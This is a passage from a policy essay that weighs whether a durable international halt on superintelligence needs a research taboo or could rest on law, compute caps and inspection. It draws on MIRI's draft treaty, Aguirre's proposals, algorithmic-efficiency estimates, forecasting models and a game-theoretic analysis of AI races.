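The list includes chip designers because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide. The restrictions can also cover other approaches to AI, such as brain-inspired systems, if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence.

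The article permits and encourages work on particular applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, as long as it does not advance general abilities. This could help politically. TsviBT suggests that a clear proposal would let people who want to do other kinds of AI research build a niche for that work, and so oppose regulation less bluntly.

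A new international body would sort restricted research into two classes. Governments would monitor "controlled" research and forbid "prohibited" research. They also could not assist prohibited research by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. A professor who taught a prohibited technique would therefore break the rules, even without running any experiments.

Which research the taboo would cover depends largely on the words "significantly" and "dramatically", to which the article attaches no numbers. Few people would call a new method dramatic if it cut the computation needed for a given result by 20%. But if ten research groups each found a separate saving of 20%, and the savings combined perfectly, the computation needed would fall to 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11% of the original.

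The treaty would create a Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, to handle doubtful cases. Researchers could ask it whether their work was restricted, and it could revise the categories as the field changed. In an emergency, the head of the international body could immediately change which research was restricted, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto.

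A thirty-day schedule is sensible for a regulation, but moral views do not change that way. Biologists who think cloning a person is wrong do not reconsider the question every month. The official list could still help define a taboo, because researchers would at least know which methods the authorities considered dangerous. For training runs, the treaty goes further by allowing only approved techniques in runs that use more than 10^22 operations. An inspector would then only have to check whether a method was on the whitelist.

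Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start with the funding and publication of restricted research, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. They would also welcome some social pressure, and expect that making the work socially unacceptable would have a real effect.

### Limiting computation instead

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) proposes limiting the computation that AI systems use and leaving research methods mostly alone. No model could use more than 10^27 operations in total for training, or run at more than 10^20 operations per second. Regulators could adjust both limits.

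Breaching the training cap by accident, or hiding a breach from colleagues, would be hard. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips running at half their rated speed would need nearly eight months to reach 10^27 operations. The cap would restrict the owners of enormous data centres but almost no one else, and it would not apply to a university researcher who invented a much better training method.

Aguirre's training cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, which forbids new training runs above 10^24 operations. In early 2025 no developer had trained a model above Aguirre's cap, but DeepSeek-V3 had already used more computation than MIRI's would allow. The caps differ because MIRI wants to stop general AI from advancing at all, while Aguirre expects his caps to prevent only runaway superintelligence. He would discourage lesser systems through regulation and strict liability, which makes developers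 pay for harm even if they were not careless. Liability would be heaviest for systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. A program like AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go brilliantly but does nothing else, would remain an acceptable tool.

Aguirre admits that better algorithms might require a lower cap, or make the amount of computation largely irrelevant. Research that the caps allow could therefore make the caps ineffective. It is also hard to imagine people being untroubled by a training run of 9 × 10^26 operations but horrified by one of 1.1 × 10^27, although they might well come to feel uneasy about gigantic training runs in general.

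### Three hard cases

Suppose a medical-imaging researcher training a network to find tumours discovers a trick that cuts the computation needed by nine-tenths and works just as well for chatbots. Article VIII encourages this kind of research but restricts the result, so the treaty requires governments to set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries. The researcher has done nothing wrong by making the discovery. It matters whether they then report it or post it online, though Aguirre's caps would allow either.

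Colleagues could reasonably condemn the researcher for publishing, but only if they noticed that the trick was general, and they might not. The work could easily take place on a cluster of up to 16 H100s, which the treaty does not monitor and which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. The researcher might test the trick only on scans and publish it in good faith in a radiology journal, where an engineer from an AI company could read it. A dangerous method would then have spread without anyone doing something colleagues would recognise as shameful.

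The safety researcher is a harder case, because the treaty is partly meant to give such researchers more time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that people prefer. This method made chatbots less likely to give harmful answers, but it also made them much more useful. Some opponents of a pause conclude from examples like this that safety research and capabilities research are almost inseparable. They add that safety researchers learn by trying their methods on real systems and correcting what goes wrong, and that the mostly theoretical work done before large language models achieved little. If they are right, a taboo on capabilities research would also stop much of the work that might make AI safe.

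Supporters of a halt reply that much safety research does not need new frontier models. Someone who wants to know why a chatbot lies can study an existing one, and companies could give outsiders access to theirs. This is a good answer to the claim that safety research would stop, though work on existing models may reveal less about the problems of much stronger ones. But restricting research to existing models does not separate safety research from capabilities research, because a method developed on an old model can still make the next one more capable.

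Article VIII has no exemption for good intentions. If the safety researcher's method significantly raised general abilities, the international body could prohibit it or allow it under supervision. Colleagues would probably care more about motive. But if they forgave anyone who was trying to make AI safer, companies would have a strong reason to describe their capabilities research as safety research, and if they forgave nobody, the taboo would apply to some of the people most worried about AI.

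Suppose a mathematician proves that some kind of learning algorithm could reach a given accuracy with far fewer examples than present methods need. The proof requires no chips or data, so a limit on computation would not restrict it. Even if the proof contained no usable algorithm, it would give engineers a reason to look for one. Scher and colleagues already suspect that much more efficient methods exist, because people learn from far less data than AI does.

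A theorem about learning is probably not an improvement in training methods on the day a mathematician proves it, but it might lead to one after a year of someone else's work. American nuclear law is a precedent for restricting such ideas. Since 1946 it has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret by default, even when a private citizen works it out. It is unclear whether this is constitutional, because when the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A bomb design is also easier to recognize as dangerous than a theorem about learning, which another mathematician would most likely admire without seeing a reason to restrict it.

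Requiring researchers to submit their work for review could make such breaches more visible. Scher suggests that organisations and individuals in sensitive areas register their research plans in advance and submit their results before publishing them. If forbidden research still took place, either the reviewers had made a mistake or someone had deliberately avoided them. A colleague who could not judge a new training method could still find out whether its inventor had submitted it. The mathematician might fall outside the system, since few people would think to put a pure mathematician on a list of dangerous researchers. Scher grants that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict.

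People can feel strongly about research done without review. A doctor who experiments on patients without ethical approval may be disgraced even if nobody is hurt. But a taboo on avoiding review would permit any research the reviewers approved, and it could not exist until a government had set up the reviews.

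## How better algorithms weaken limits on hardware

The first two premises of the argument for a taboo are that limits on hardware weaken as algorithms improve, and that a lasting halt therefore has to stop the research itself. Rough estimates based on researchers' measurements support the first premise well but the second only partly, because research also needs chips.

### How fast the required compute falls

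Suppose a laboratory needs 10^26 operations to train a model this year. If methods improve sixfold each year, it can train an equally good model with about 1.7 × 10^25 operations next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. Partway through the third year, it could train such a model on its existing chips with fewer than 10^24 operations, which is MIRI's limit on new training runs.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at sixfold as their central estimate. AI models quickly outgrow the tests that people set them, which makes it hard to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2025. The researchers got round this by using 1,324 scores to place 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F like this:

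C = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b covers everything else, chiefly better methods and data. To separate the two, the researchers compared small and large models within three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same family share a recipe, so differences between them should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Capability can therefore stay the same while ln F falls by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, each year, which means that the compute needed, F, falls by a factor of roughly 6 (e^1.77) each year.

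The estimate is very uncertain. The Llama 2 family implies a fourfold improvement each year and Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. With statistical error, the range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. A second measure, which follows the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable ones, gives about ninefold. Ho and colleagues also had to assume that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, because they had too little data to check. That is a problem for anyone planning a halt, which would leave only the small runs, because methods might well improve faster at 10^25 operations than at 10^21.

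Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the announcement. Kaplan also thought that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. California and New York use that threshold to decide which models their AI safety laws cover. Aguirre's proposed cap is ten times higher, so it would not have stopped any of the Claude models trained below the states' threshold.

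Some of the gains came from new kinds of training. Developers first train a model to predict text, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the training program rewards success. 机器之心 gives the example of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were equally good at predicting text after the first stage. Yet they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's overall index of capability. The improvement must have come mostly from what the company did after the first stage.

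backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, called the announcement "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. A third, Vladimir Nesov, was less alarmed because the announcement said only "most", so the strongest models may have used more compute. Nesov guessed that Fable 5, a leading Claude model from June 2026, took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and that methods found since then would cut this to 10^26. On those guesses, a developer would still need a hundred times MIRI's limit to build such a model. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, that margin would last about two and a half years.

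### Research needs chips too

All these rates come from years when the supply of chips was growing quickly, and they might not hold during a halt. Researchers have to test new training methods in experiments, which take a great deal of computing. felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, puts the final training run at only about 10% of the computing that goes into AI research and development. Kaplan similarly argues that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for research, even though single training runs no longer need to be enormous.

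The AI Futures Model is an attempt to work out how much this matters. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes it as a forecast of when AI will reach milestones such as an automated coder, meaning AI that can take over all coding, and superintelligence. In a 2026 LessWrong discussion of Senator Sanders's plan to stop the building of data centres, a member of the team behind the model posted the model's forecast for a case in which computing power for training and experiments stops growing. The forecast used the settings of a colleague, Daniel Kokotajlo.

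| When compute stops growing | Automated coder arrives | Further wait for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | about 4 years |

The post also reconstructs why the 2027 freeze makes such a difference. The team estimates, drawing on interviews and surveys, that a laboratory with ten times as much computing power for experiments gets about 2.5 times as much research done. That computing power was growing by a factor of about three a year, and the team expected this to slow to two by 2030. Growth at those rates adds 30% to 55% to research effort each year. A hundred times as many people would only double or triple research effort, and the workforce was growing by a factor of 1.5 to 2 a year, so workforce growth added 10% to 20% a year. With middle values of 40% and 15%, computing power accounts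 for ln 1.4 / (ln 1.4 + ln 1.15), or about 70%, of the growth in research effort.

If the number of chips stops growing, research effort grows at only 30% of its former pace. In the model, algorithmic progress eventually slows to 30% of its former rate too, but this takes years because laboratories keep the chips they already have. Over the first twelve years, algorithmic progress averages about half its former rate. Training runs also stop growing, which by itself removes roughly half of all progress. The remaining half comes from better algorithms and advances at about half its former rate, so overall progress falls to about a quarter of its former rate, and what would have taken three years takes twelve.

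A freeze in 2029 delays the automated coder by about one year, compared with nine for a freeze at the start of 2027. By 2029, laboratories would have had two more years of growth, giving them perhaps four to nine times as much computing power, and the automated coder would be little more than a year away. A shortage of computing power takes years to slow progress, so it would have little effect in that time. If AI has advanced faster than the model predicted, a freeze at the start of 2027 would therefore also delay the automated coder by less than nine years.

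The dates are rough. The December 2025 version of the model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor had, so changing the assumptions can easily move a date as much as a policy does. But other people have reached similar conclusions. Another participant in the same discussion had already guessed that stopping the growth of hardware would slow progress to about a quarter of its speed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. It assumes that investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, so slower growth in compute slows that progress too. This assumption rules out software improving itself ever faster without new hardware, which is the possibility that most worries advocates of a research ban.

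### How long a limit would hold

A short formula shows how much difference a slowdown in research makes. Let g be the factor by which better methods normally cut the required compute each year. Let s be the share of that progress which survives the halt, measured in logarithms, so that the yearly factor becomes g^s. Finally, let K be the total fall in required compute that would bring a forbidden system within the limit. After T years the requirement has fallen by a factor of g^(sT). Setting this equal to K gives:

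T = ln K / (s ln g)

If a dangerous system would take 10^27 operations with today's methods and the law allows 10^24, K is 1,000. The table shows how many years the limit would hold at Ho and colleagues' central estimate of sixfold, and at the fourfold and twentyfold rates they found for Llama 2 and Llama 3.1.

| Share of normal progress that survives (s) | g = 4 | g = 6 | g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
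| 100% | 5.0 years | 3.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | 10.0 years | 7.7 years | 4.6 years |
| 30% | 16.6 years | 12.9 years | 7.7 years |
| 10% | 50 years | 39 years | 23 years |

In the AI Futures Model, s, the share of normal algorithmic progress that continues, falls towards 30% when compute stops growing. If algorithms normally improve sixfold a year, a limit on hardware would then last about a decade instead of four years, which is still far from durable. For a halt to last 20 years, s would have to stay below about 19%. A 50-year halt would require s below 8%, which means stopping more than nine-tenths of normal progress throughout.

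Regulators could also lower the cap as methods improved. Each tenfold cut adds 1.3 years if research continues at full speed, but 13 years if restrictions slow it to a tenth of that speed, so lowering the cap and restricting research make each other more effective. But MIRI's treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, and such a cluster, running at half its rated speed, can perform about 2.5 × 10^23 operations in a year. Enforcing a cap much below that would require inspectors to monitor small university machines, which limits how low the cap can practically go.

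K is a guess, because nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take. If it would take 10^30 operations with today's methods, K is a million and every figure in the table doubles. If today's largest training runs already use almost enough, K may be only 100, and the figures fall by a third.

The formula also assumes that methods keep improving at a steady rate and that the required compute can keep falling forever. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, because good ideas may get harder to find and there must be some minimum amount of computation below which no method will work. If that minimum were above the legal cap, the cap would work indefinitely without a ban on research. But the minimum could easily be far below the compute used today, since people learn from much less data than AI does.

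A more serious objection is that progress might stall without large training runs. The sixfold figure measures how quickly developers learn to do the same thing with less compute, while a halt is meant to prevent things that nobody has yet done with any amount of compute. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought that researchers who had the recipe for superintelligence and ten years to study it would find a way to run it in a single data centre, but that discovering the recipe in a single data centre would be much harder. This seems right, and it fits Scher's observation that many ideas do well in small experiments and then fail in large ones. Researchers who cannot run large experiments will find it hard to tell which of their ideas matter. However, they could still learn from existing frontier models, and they would have a long time to work.

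### Whether the research has to stop

*Why a research ban?*, part of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, argues for banning research as well as large training runs because better algorithms are "just as deadly as better hardware". It notes that a single paper in 2017 set off the development of large language models by describing an algorithm that made them practical to train on specialised chips. Nobody knows how many more such breakthroughs it would take before AI could do AI research and build its own successors; it could be one or five. If people could train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, attempts to prevent superintelligence would have to become much more onerous, and they would fail sooner.

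As an argument about the worst case, this is strong. One paper did change the field, and another could do the same whatever the average rate of progress. Even Matthew Barnett, who is sceptical of a taboo, expects training advanced AI to become cheap. The supplement's rough guess is that a law against publishing new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations, leaving the police and intelligence agencies to handle the rest.

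If 99.9% of researchers quit, progress would fall by less than 99.9%. The AI Futures team estimated that a hundred times as many people would at most triple research effort. Applying that estimate in reverse, and well beyond its intended range, implies that a field with a thousandth of its people would keep about 19% of its research effort. That reduction would be just about enough for a 20-year halt. The same kind of arithmetic gives a larger effect for chips. If ten times as much computing power multiplies research effort by 2.5, then cutting computing power to a thousandth divides research effort by 2.5 three times, or by about 16, which leaves 6%. The limit in the example would then hold for about 60 years.

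The number 60 deserves little weight, because the estimates describe modest changes around present conditions, and a field with a thousandth of its chips might work quite differently. The estimates also count researchers, while the AI Futures team's own post says that their quality matters much more than their quantity. If the few people a company would trust with a frontier budget stopped, because of a law or out of shame, the loss would be much greater than their number suggests. A ban that deterred only mediocre researchers would achieve very little.

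The comparison does show that the second premise omits an option. Besides stopping large training runs or stopping research, governments could ration the chips that researchers use for experiments. felipecalerof proposes a cap on a company's total computing for research, with a tax below the cap and a separate limit on individual training runs as a backstop. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict the computing that AI companies spend on making models more capable, and define which work should count. Both proposals are meant to slow companies down rather than halt the field, and neither would require anyone to judge whether a theorem is dangerous.

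How well rationing computation would work depends on how much research can be done with very little of it. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that take little computation as negligible. Scher's work suggests otherwise, finding that eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations behind two leading models. A ration strict enough to stop such work would in effect be a research ban. A looser one would let researchers accumulate promising ideas, even if they could not find out which of them worked at scale.

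These ideas would accumulate. felipecalerof calls the gap between what people are allowed to build and what they could build an overhang, and argues that it makes a limit harder to enforce in two ways. As the cost falls, more countries and companies become able to exceed the limit, and each has more to gain from doing so because the available jump in capability keeps growing. If two or three governments could break a halt at the start, dozens might be able to after fifteen years. Rationing chips could probably sustain a halt of five or ten years without any ban on ideas. But advocates of a halt are right that one lasting several decades would also need something to hold back research on small machines, unless progress stalls on its own.

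### If AI agents do the research

People who broke a ban or a taboo would have less need of willing colleagues if software could do the research, and OpenAI is trying to build such software. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It estimates that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, do three days' work for every day its human researchers put in, according to Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). By October the agents were finishing 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them, according to The Rundown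 AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A second OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, put the figure for March at 23%. The agents' success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

The evidence that AI can come up with good research ideas is much weaker than the evidence that it can do many small research tasks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave AI agents thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and asked them to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents had never seen the human method, in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. The best agent achieved 15% of the human method's gain. OpenAI's own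 account is consistent with this, since people there still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much faster research is going as a result. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

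Today's AI agents could already replace some of the engineers who refused to help with forbidden research. In the AI Futures Model, extra coding labour can raise research effort by at most a factor of 15, however much is added, because experiments become the bottleneck. A 15-fold increase would nearly cancel the effect of cutting the computing power available for experiments to a thousandth, though with so few chips the bottleneck would presumably come much sooner.

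Agents also need chips. By the autumn of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. A limit on hardware would reduce the number of both agents and experiments, whereas a taboo would affect only the people in charge of them. Automation therefore makes a taboo less effective compared with hardware limits, at least until better methods make agents cheap to run.

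If a halt began before anyone had built an automated researcher, lawbreakers would be left with agents like those in Owen and Bye's experiment, which can help with the work but rarely come up with the idea. If the halt began later, a single stolen or published copy of an automated researcher might be able to come up with the ideas as well.

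## Whether law and inspection could hold without a taboo

Governments do not have to stop people thinking about AI to stop them building it. A dangerous project also needs chips, electricity, money and skilled staff, and its organisers have to hide all of them for months or years. People who trust law argue that ordinary enforcement can deny a project enough of these things to stop it, even if nobody finds the work shameful. If they are right, the third premise of the argument for a taboo, that law and inspection alone cannot stop the research, is false, and so is the fifth, that only a taboo can.

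In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, another part of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that governments already restrict many things. American companies cannot enrich uranium without government oversight, and every American state makes hairdressers pass a licensing exam. Hardly anyone thinks cutting hair is wrong in itself, so strict regulation doesn't need a taboo. But much of AI research, unlike a haircut, happens where no outsider can see it.

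### Enforcing the draft treaty

MIRI's draft treaty starts by controlling chips. Within 120 days, each member country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s on its territory and bring it into a facility declared to the new international body. The country would hand over a register of the chips, with serial numbers where possible, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and permission. A broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

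Scher and colleagues expect that data centres with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and that those with 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think it might be quite difficult to find clusters of fewer than 100. For the smaller ones, the authorities would have to work from sales records and interviews with the technicians who build data centres.

Anyone who wanted to train a model with more than 10^22 operations would first have to show officials the code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 operations. To check that a data centre was only running old models, inspectors could install cameras, measure its power use and network traffic, or rerun some of its work to see whether the results matched.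 They could also require slow cables between chips, because chips exchange much more data when training a model than when running one. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

To enforce the ban on research, each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with people working near the forbidden areas and punish those who worked in them. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of who employed them, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The treaty would also require members to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum, and no confidentiality agreement could stop an employee from reporting a breach.

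A country suspected of cheating would have 36 hours to respond and five days to explain. If the Executive Council then called a challenge inspection, the country would have to open the site within 24 hours. The council could answer a breach with closer monitoring, the removal of chips or a call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage the hardware, seize it or destroy it by military force, and other members would agree not to retaliate. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters first. The remaining members could still attack if it went on to develop superintelligence.

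The council is probably the weakest point, because the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own military bases. The other country would still be spying, and a refusal would look suspicious, but a government that only suspects cheating may decide to cheat too.

None of the treaty's provisions require anyone to feel revulsion at AI research. Even the whistleblowing provisions rely on fear of superintelligence rather than revulsion, which Scher and colleagues hope would lead people on a secret project to report it. In 2025 they thought the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but warned that further AI progress could weaken it and that the political will did not exist.

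Governments might not even need to ban research. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) describe a simpler plan in which the world stops making new AI chips, which rival countries could easily verify. They think this might delay dangerous AI by decades even without restrictions on research, depending on how soon it began. That estimate looks optimistic compared with the AI Futures Model, in which algorithms keep improving during a freeze, though more slowly. The plan would also become less effective the longer governments waited. Barnett and colleagues cited a forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years.

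### Why Yudkowsky relies on law

Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* in April 2026, after an attack on Sam Altman's home. He argues that lawful force differs from other violence because people can learn the rules and stay out of trouble. Enforcement of a ban should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". For almost everyone, a rule against smuggling chips and building an illegal data centre would add very little to the list of things they must not do.

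A law can also cover everybody at once. Yudkowsky expects that if Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, the company would replace him. Researchers say somebody else would take their jobs if they resigned, and he thinks they are right. Stopping 5% of AI research would only delay the disaster a little, rather than save 5% of the lives at stake. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* applies the same reasoning to countries. It opposes an American ban on new data centres because other countries could still build superintelligence, and calls for an international "trust, but verify" regime instead.

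This is a good argument against relying on conscience. If half the world's AI researchers accepted a taboo, it might still achieve little, since the money and chips would go to the other half. But Colbourn can accept the argument's conclusion that a halt needs law, and it remains open whether law would be enough.

Yudkowsky's main example on this question is nuclear weapons. In the 1940s and 1950s, some people thought that only a world dictatorship could prevent every country from acquiring them. Governments then slowed the spread of the weapons for decades without making ordinary people answer to nuclear inspectors. However, Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan and Israel built the bomb outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that North Korea did so after leaving it. They also say that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. By that standard, a record with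 four failures would not be good enough for AI, though it is respectable for nuclear weapons.

Yudkowsky answers that enforcement has to be more determined. The great powers must convince everyone that their terror of superintelligence outweighs their reluctance to use military force. If North Korea built an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips, they should demand its shutdown and, if diplomacy failed, destroy it with conventional weapons, despite North Korea's nuclear arsenal. Such a threat is believable only if the leaders making it really are afraid of superintelligence.

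### When stopping would serve a country's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out how bad a catastrophe would have to be for governments to hold back out of self-interest. In its model, two countries each choose to race or pause. A country scores 1 if it builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it. If its rival does so, the country scores 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. If the winner loses control, both countries score −C. A country that pauses takes every precaution and never loses control. One that races and builds superintelligence first has a 15% chance of losing control.

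Racing improves a country's chance of getting there first. Against an equally capable rival that pauses, the chance is 1/(1 + e^(−0.15/σ)), where σ measures how uncertain the technology is. With σ at 0.1, that is about 82%. Suppose also that the winner takes everything, so W is 1. A country that races alone can then expect to score:

0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C) ≈ 0.695 − 0.123C

If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, so each has an expected score of 0.5. Racing alone therefore has a lower expected score than pausing once C passes about 1.6, when a catastrophe is more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. The table shows the expected scores for three values of C.

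| A country's expected score | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| It pauses and its rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would be better off if both paused. Once C passes about 8.9, each does better by pausing even if its rival races.

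When C is 3, a country does best to pause if it expects its rival to pause, and to race if it expects its rival to race. The two laboratories in the earlier example faced the same choice once a norm meant that racing alone would bring disapproval. Here, fear of a catastrophe has the same effect without any disapproval, which counts directly against the fifth premise. Inspectors would be most useful in this situation, because they could assure each government that the other had stopped.

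The result also depends on W and the capability gap. If the loser keeps some of the benefits and W is 0.7, the thresholds for C fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. A large lead makes a joint pause harder. With W at 1 and a capability gap of 0.2, the leader would pause regardless of what its rival did once C exceeded about 1.4, but the laggard would take the chance to overtake unless C exceeded about 3.6.

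The model has a serious limitation as evidence about a durable halt, because the score of 0.5 for a joint pause comes entirely from the chance of building superintelligence safely afterwards. The countries are therefore choosing a delay with better precautions, and the model doesn't include how they would value going without superintelligence for decades. They also choose only once, whereas governments in a 20-year halt would have to keep choosing as the technology got cheaper. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real races unfold over time and that elections can reward decisions that are bad for a country in the long run.

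C also depends on what leaders believe. Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried, and cite opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and President Biden's executive order on AI safety from the same year. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Self-interest could probably sustain a halt while leaders were afraid, but one election could bring in a leader who was less worried.

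### What inspectors would miss

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, supports building the capacity to slow AI down but thinks that the difficulty of monitoring algorithmic research could significantly limit how long a halt lasts, especially between countries that do not trust each other. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity.)

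Scher and colleagues concede much of this. They think a determined intelligence service would notice a large project with many researchers and AI chips, but might miss a few people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers. To catch them, a government would have to watch people instead of buildings. Barnett and colleagues list ways to do this, including tracking key researchers' locations and employers, and monitoring their computers. They consider the tracking technically ready but think the monitoring needs significant further work.

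Keeping track of a few hundred former employees of AI companies might be tolerable, and governments already vet people who work with nuclear secrets. But monitoring what researchers do on their own computers is intrusive, and a halt that depended on it would support the surveillance reading of the claim.

### Free speech, repeal and willing officials

American courts might not allow a ban on publishing research. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers what would happen if the government classified AI research as it classifies nuclear secrets. Courts presume that prior restraints, which are orders that block publication in advance, are unconstitutional. To justify one, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The government had direct evidence of what the hydrogen bomb could do, but Mark and Scher wrote that nobody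 had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. They also found no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, even a risk of extinction. A treaty would not solve the problem, because the Constitution overrides treaties.

American law allows more control over machines than over research. Chips are not speech, and Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect a model's weights either, since these numbers instruct a computer and don't communicate ideas between people. It probably does protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with each other, and past disputes over encryption software support that view. So the government has the least legal power over research, which also gives inspectors the least to examine. It could still withdraw funding, or license the release of models if the rules were clear, decisions were prompt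 and developers could challenge those decisions in court.

Legislatures can also repeal laws, and governments can leave treaties. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles, which was supposed to last indefinitely. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it. Still, the treaty lasted 32 years, which would be long enough for a halt meant to last 20. A taboo would make repeal less likely, because few politicians would want to defend something their voters found disgusting. But ordinary popularity can also protect a law, as it protects state pensions in many countries.

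The people who enforce a halt also need some commitment to it. If the halt worked, inspectors would spend years checking data centres and finding no violations, while engineers told them that the danger had been exaggerated. Some would get careless or take jobs with the companies they inspected. A norm would help, but it need not be a taboo. Tax inspectors can do their jobs well without finding tax evasion unthinkable, because they are paid and take some pride in their work. Enforcement probably does need this kind of professional duty. No law works entirely without such support, and the strict form of the third premise is right to that extent.

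### The 99.9% and informed fear

*Why a research ban?* guesses, without data, that a law would deter perhaps 99.9% of people. The number left undeterred depends on which group one counts. If 10 million people have basic technical knowledge of AI, it would be 10,000. Among the 70,000 people who attend the top conferences, it would be 70, and among the 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies, five. The undeterred would also not be a random sample. The supplement notes that some people in the industry already say proudly that AI should replace humanity, and that they might form an underground network to share results.

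The figure also assumes serious enforcement. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind something like the response to a person enriching uranium in a garage, which the authorities would investigate very thoroughly. Millions of drivers break speed limits, by contrast, because the police rarely stop them and the fines are small.

They add that research would slow even more if people widely understood that it was liable to kill everyone. That would be informed fear, which is prudence rather than a taboo. Such fear would help enforcement because anyone who built an uncontrollable superintelligence would be among its victims, whereas most criminals expect somebody else to suffer.

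How the heads of AI companies behave now is weak evidence of how they would behave under an enforced worldwide ban. Scher and colleagues quote Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that things go "really quite catastrophically wrong", and Altman's description of superintelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, yet both kept building. People in their position often say that somebody else would do it if they didn't, and a ban would take away most of that excuse.

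A researcher who believes in the danger but is sure of having solved it is a harder case. Such a person is probably more likely to break the law than someone who wants humanity to die, and more likely to attract money and friends. A taboo might stop this researcher even though fear would not. Fear may also fade if the halt succeeds. After 20 years without a disaster, young researchers might reasonably ask whether there had ever been much danger, and the halt would have prevented anyone from finding out.

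### Laws that create norms

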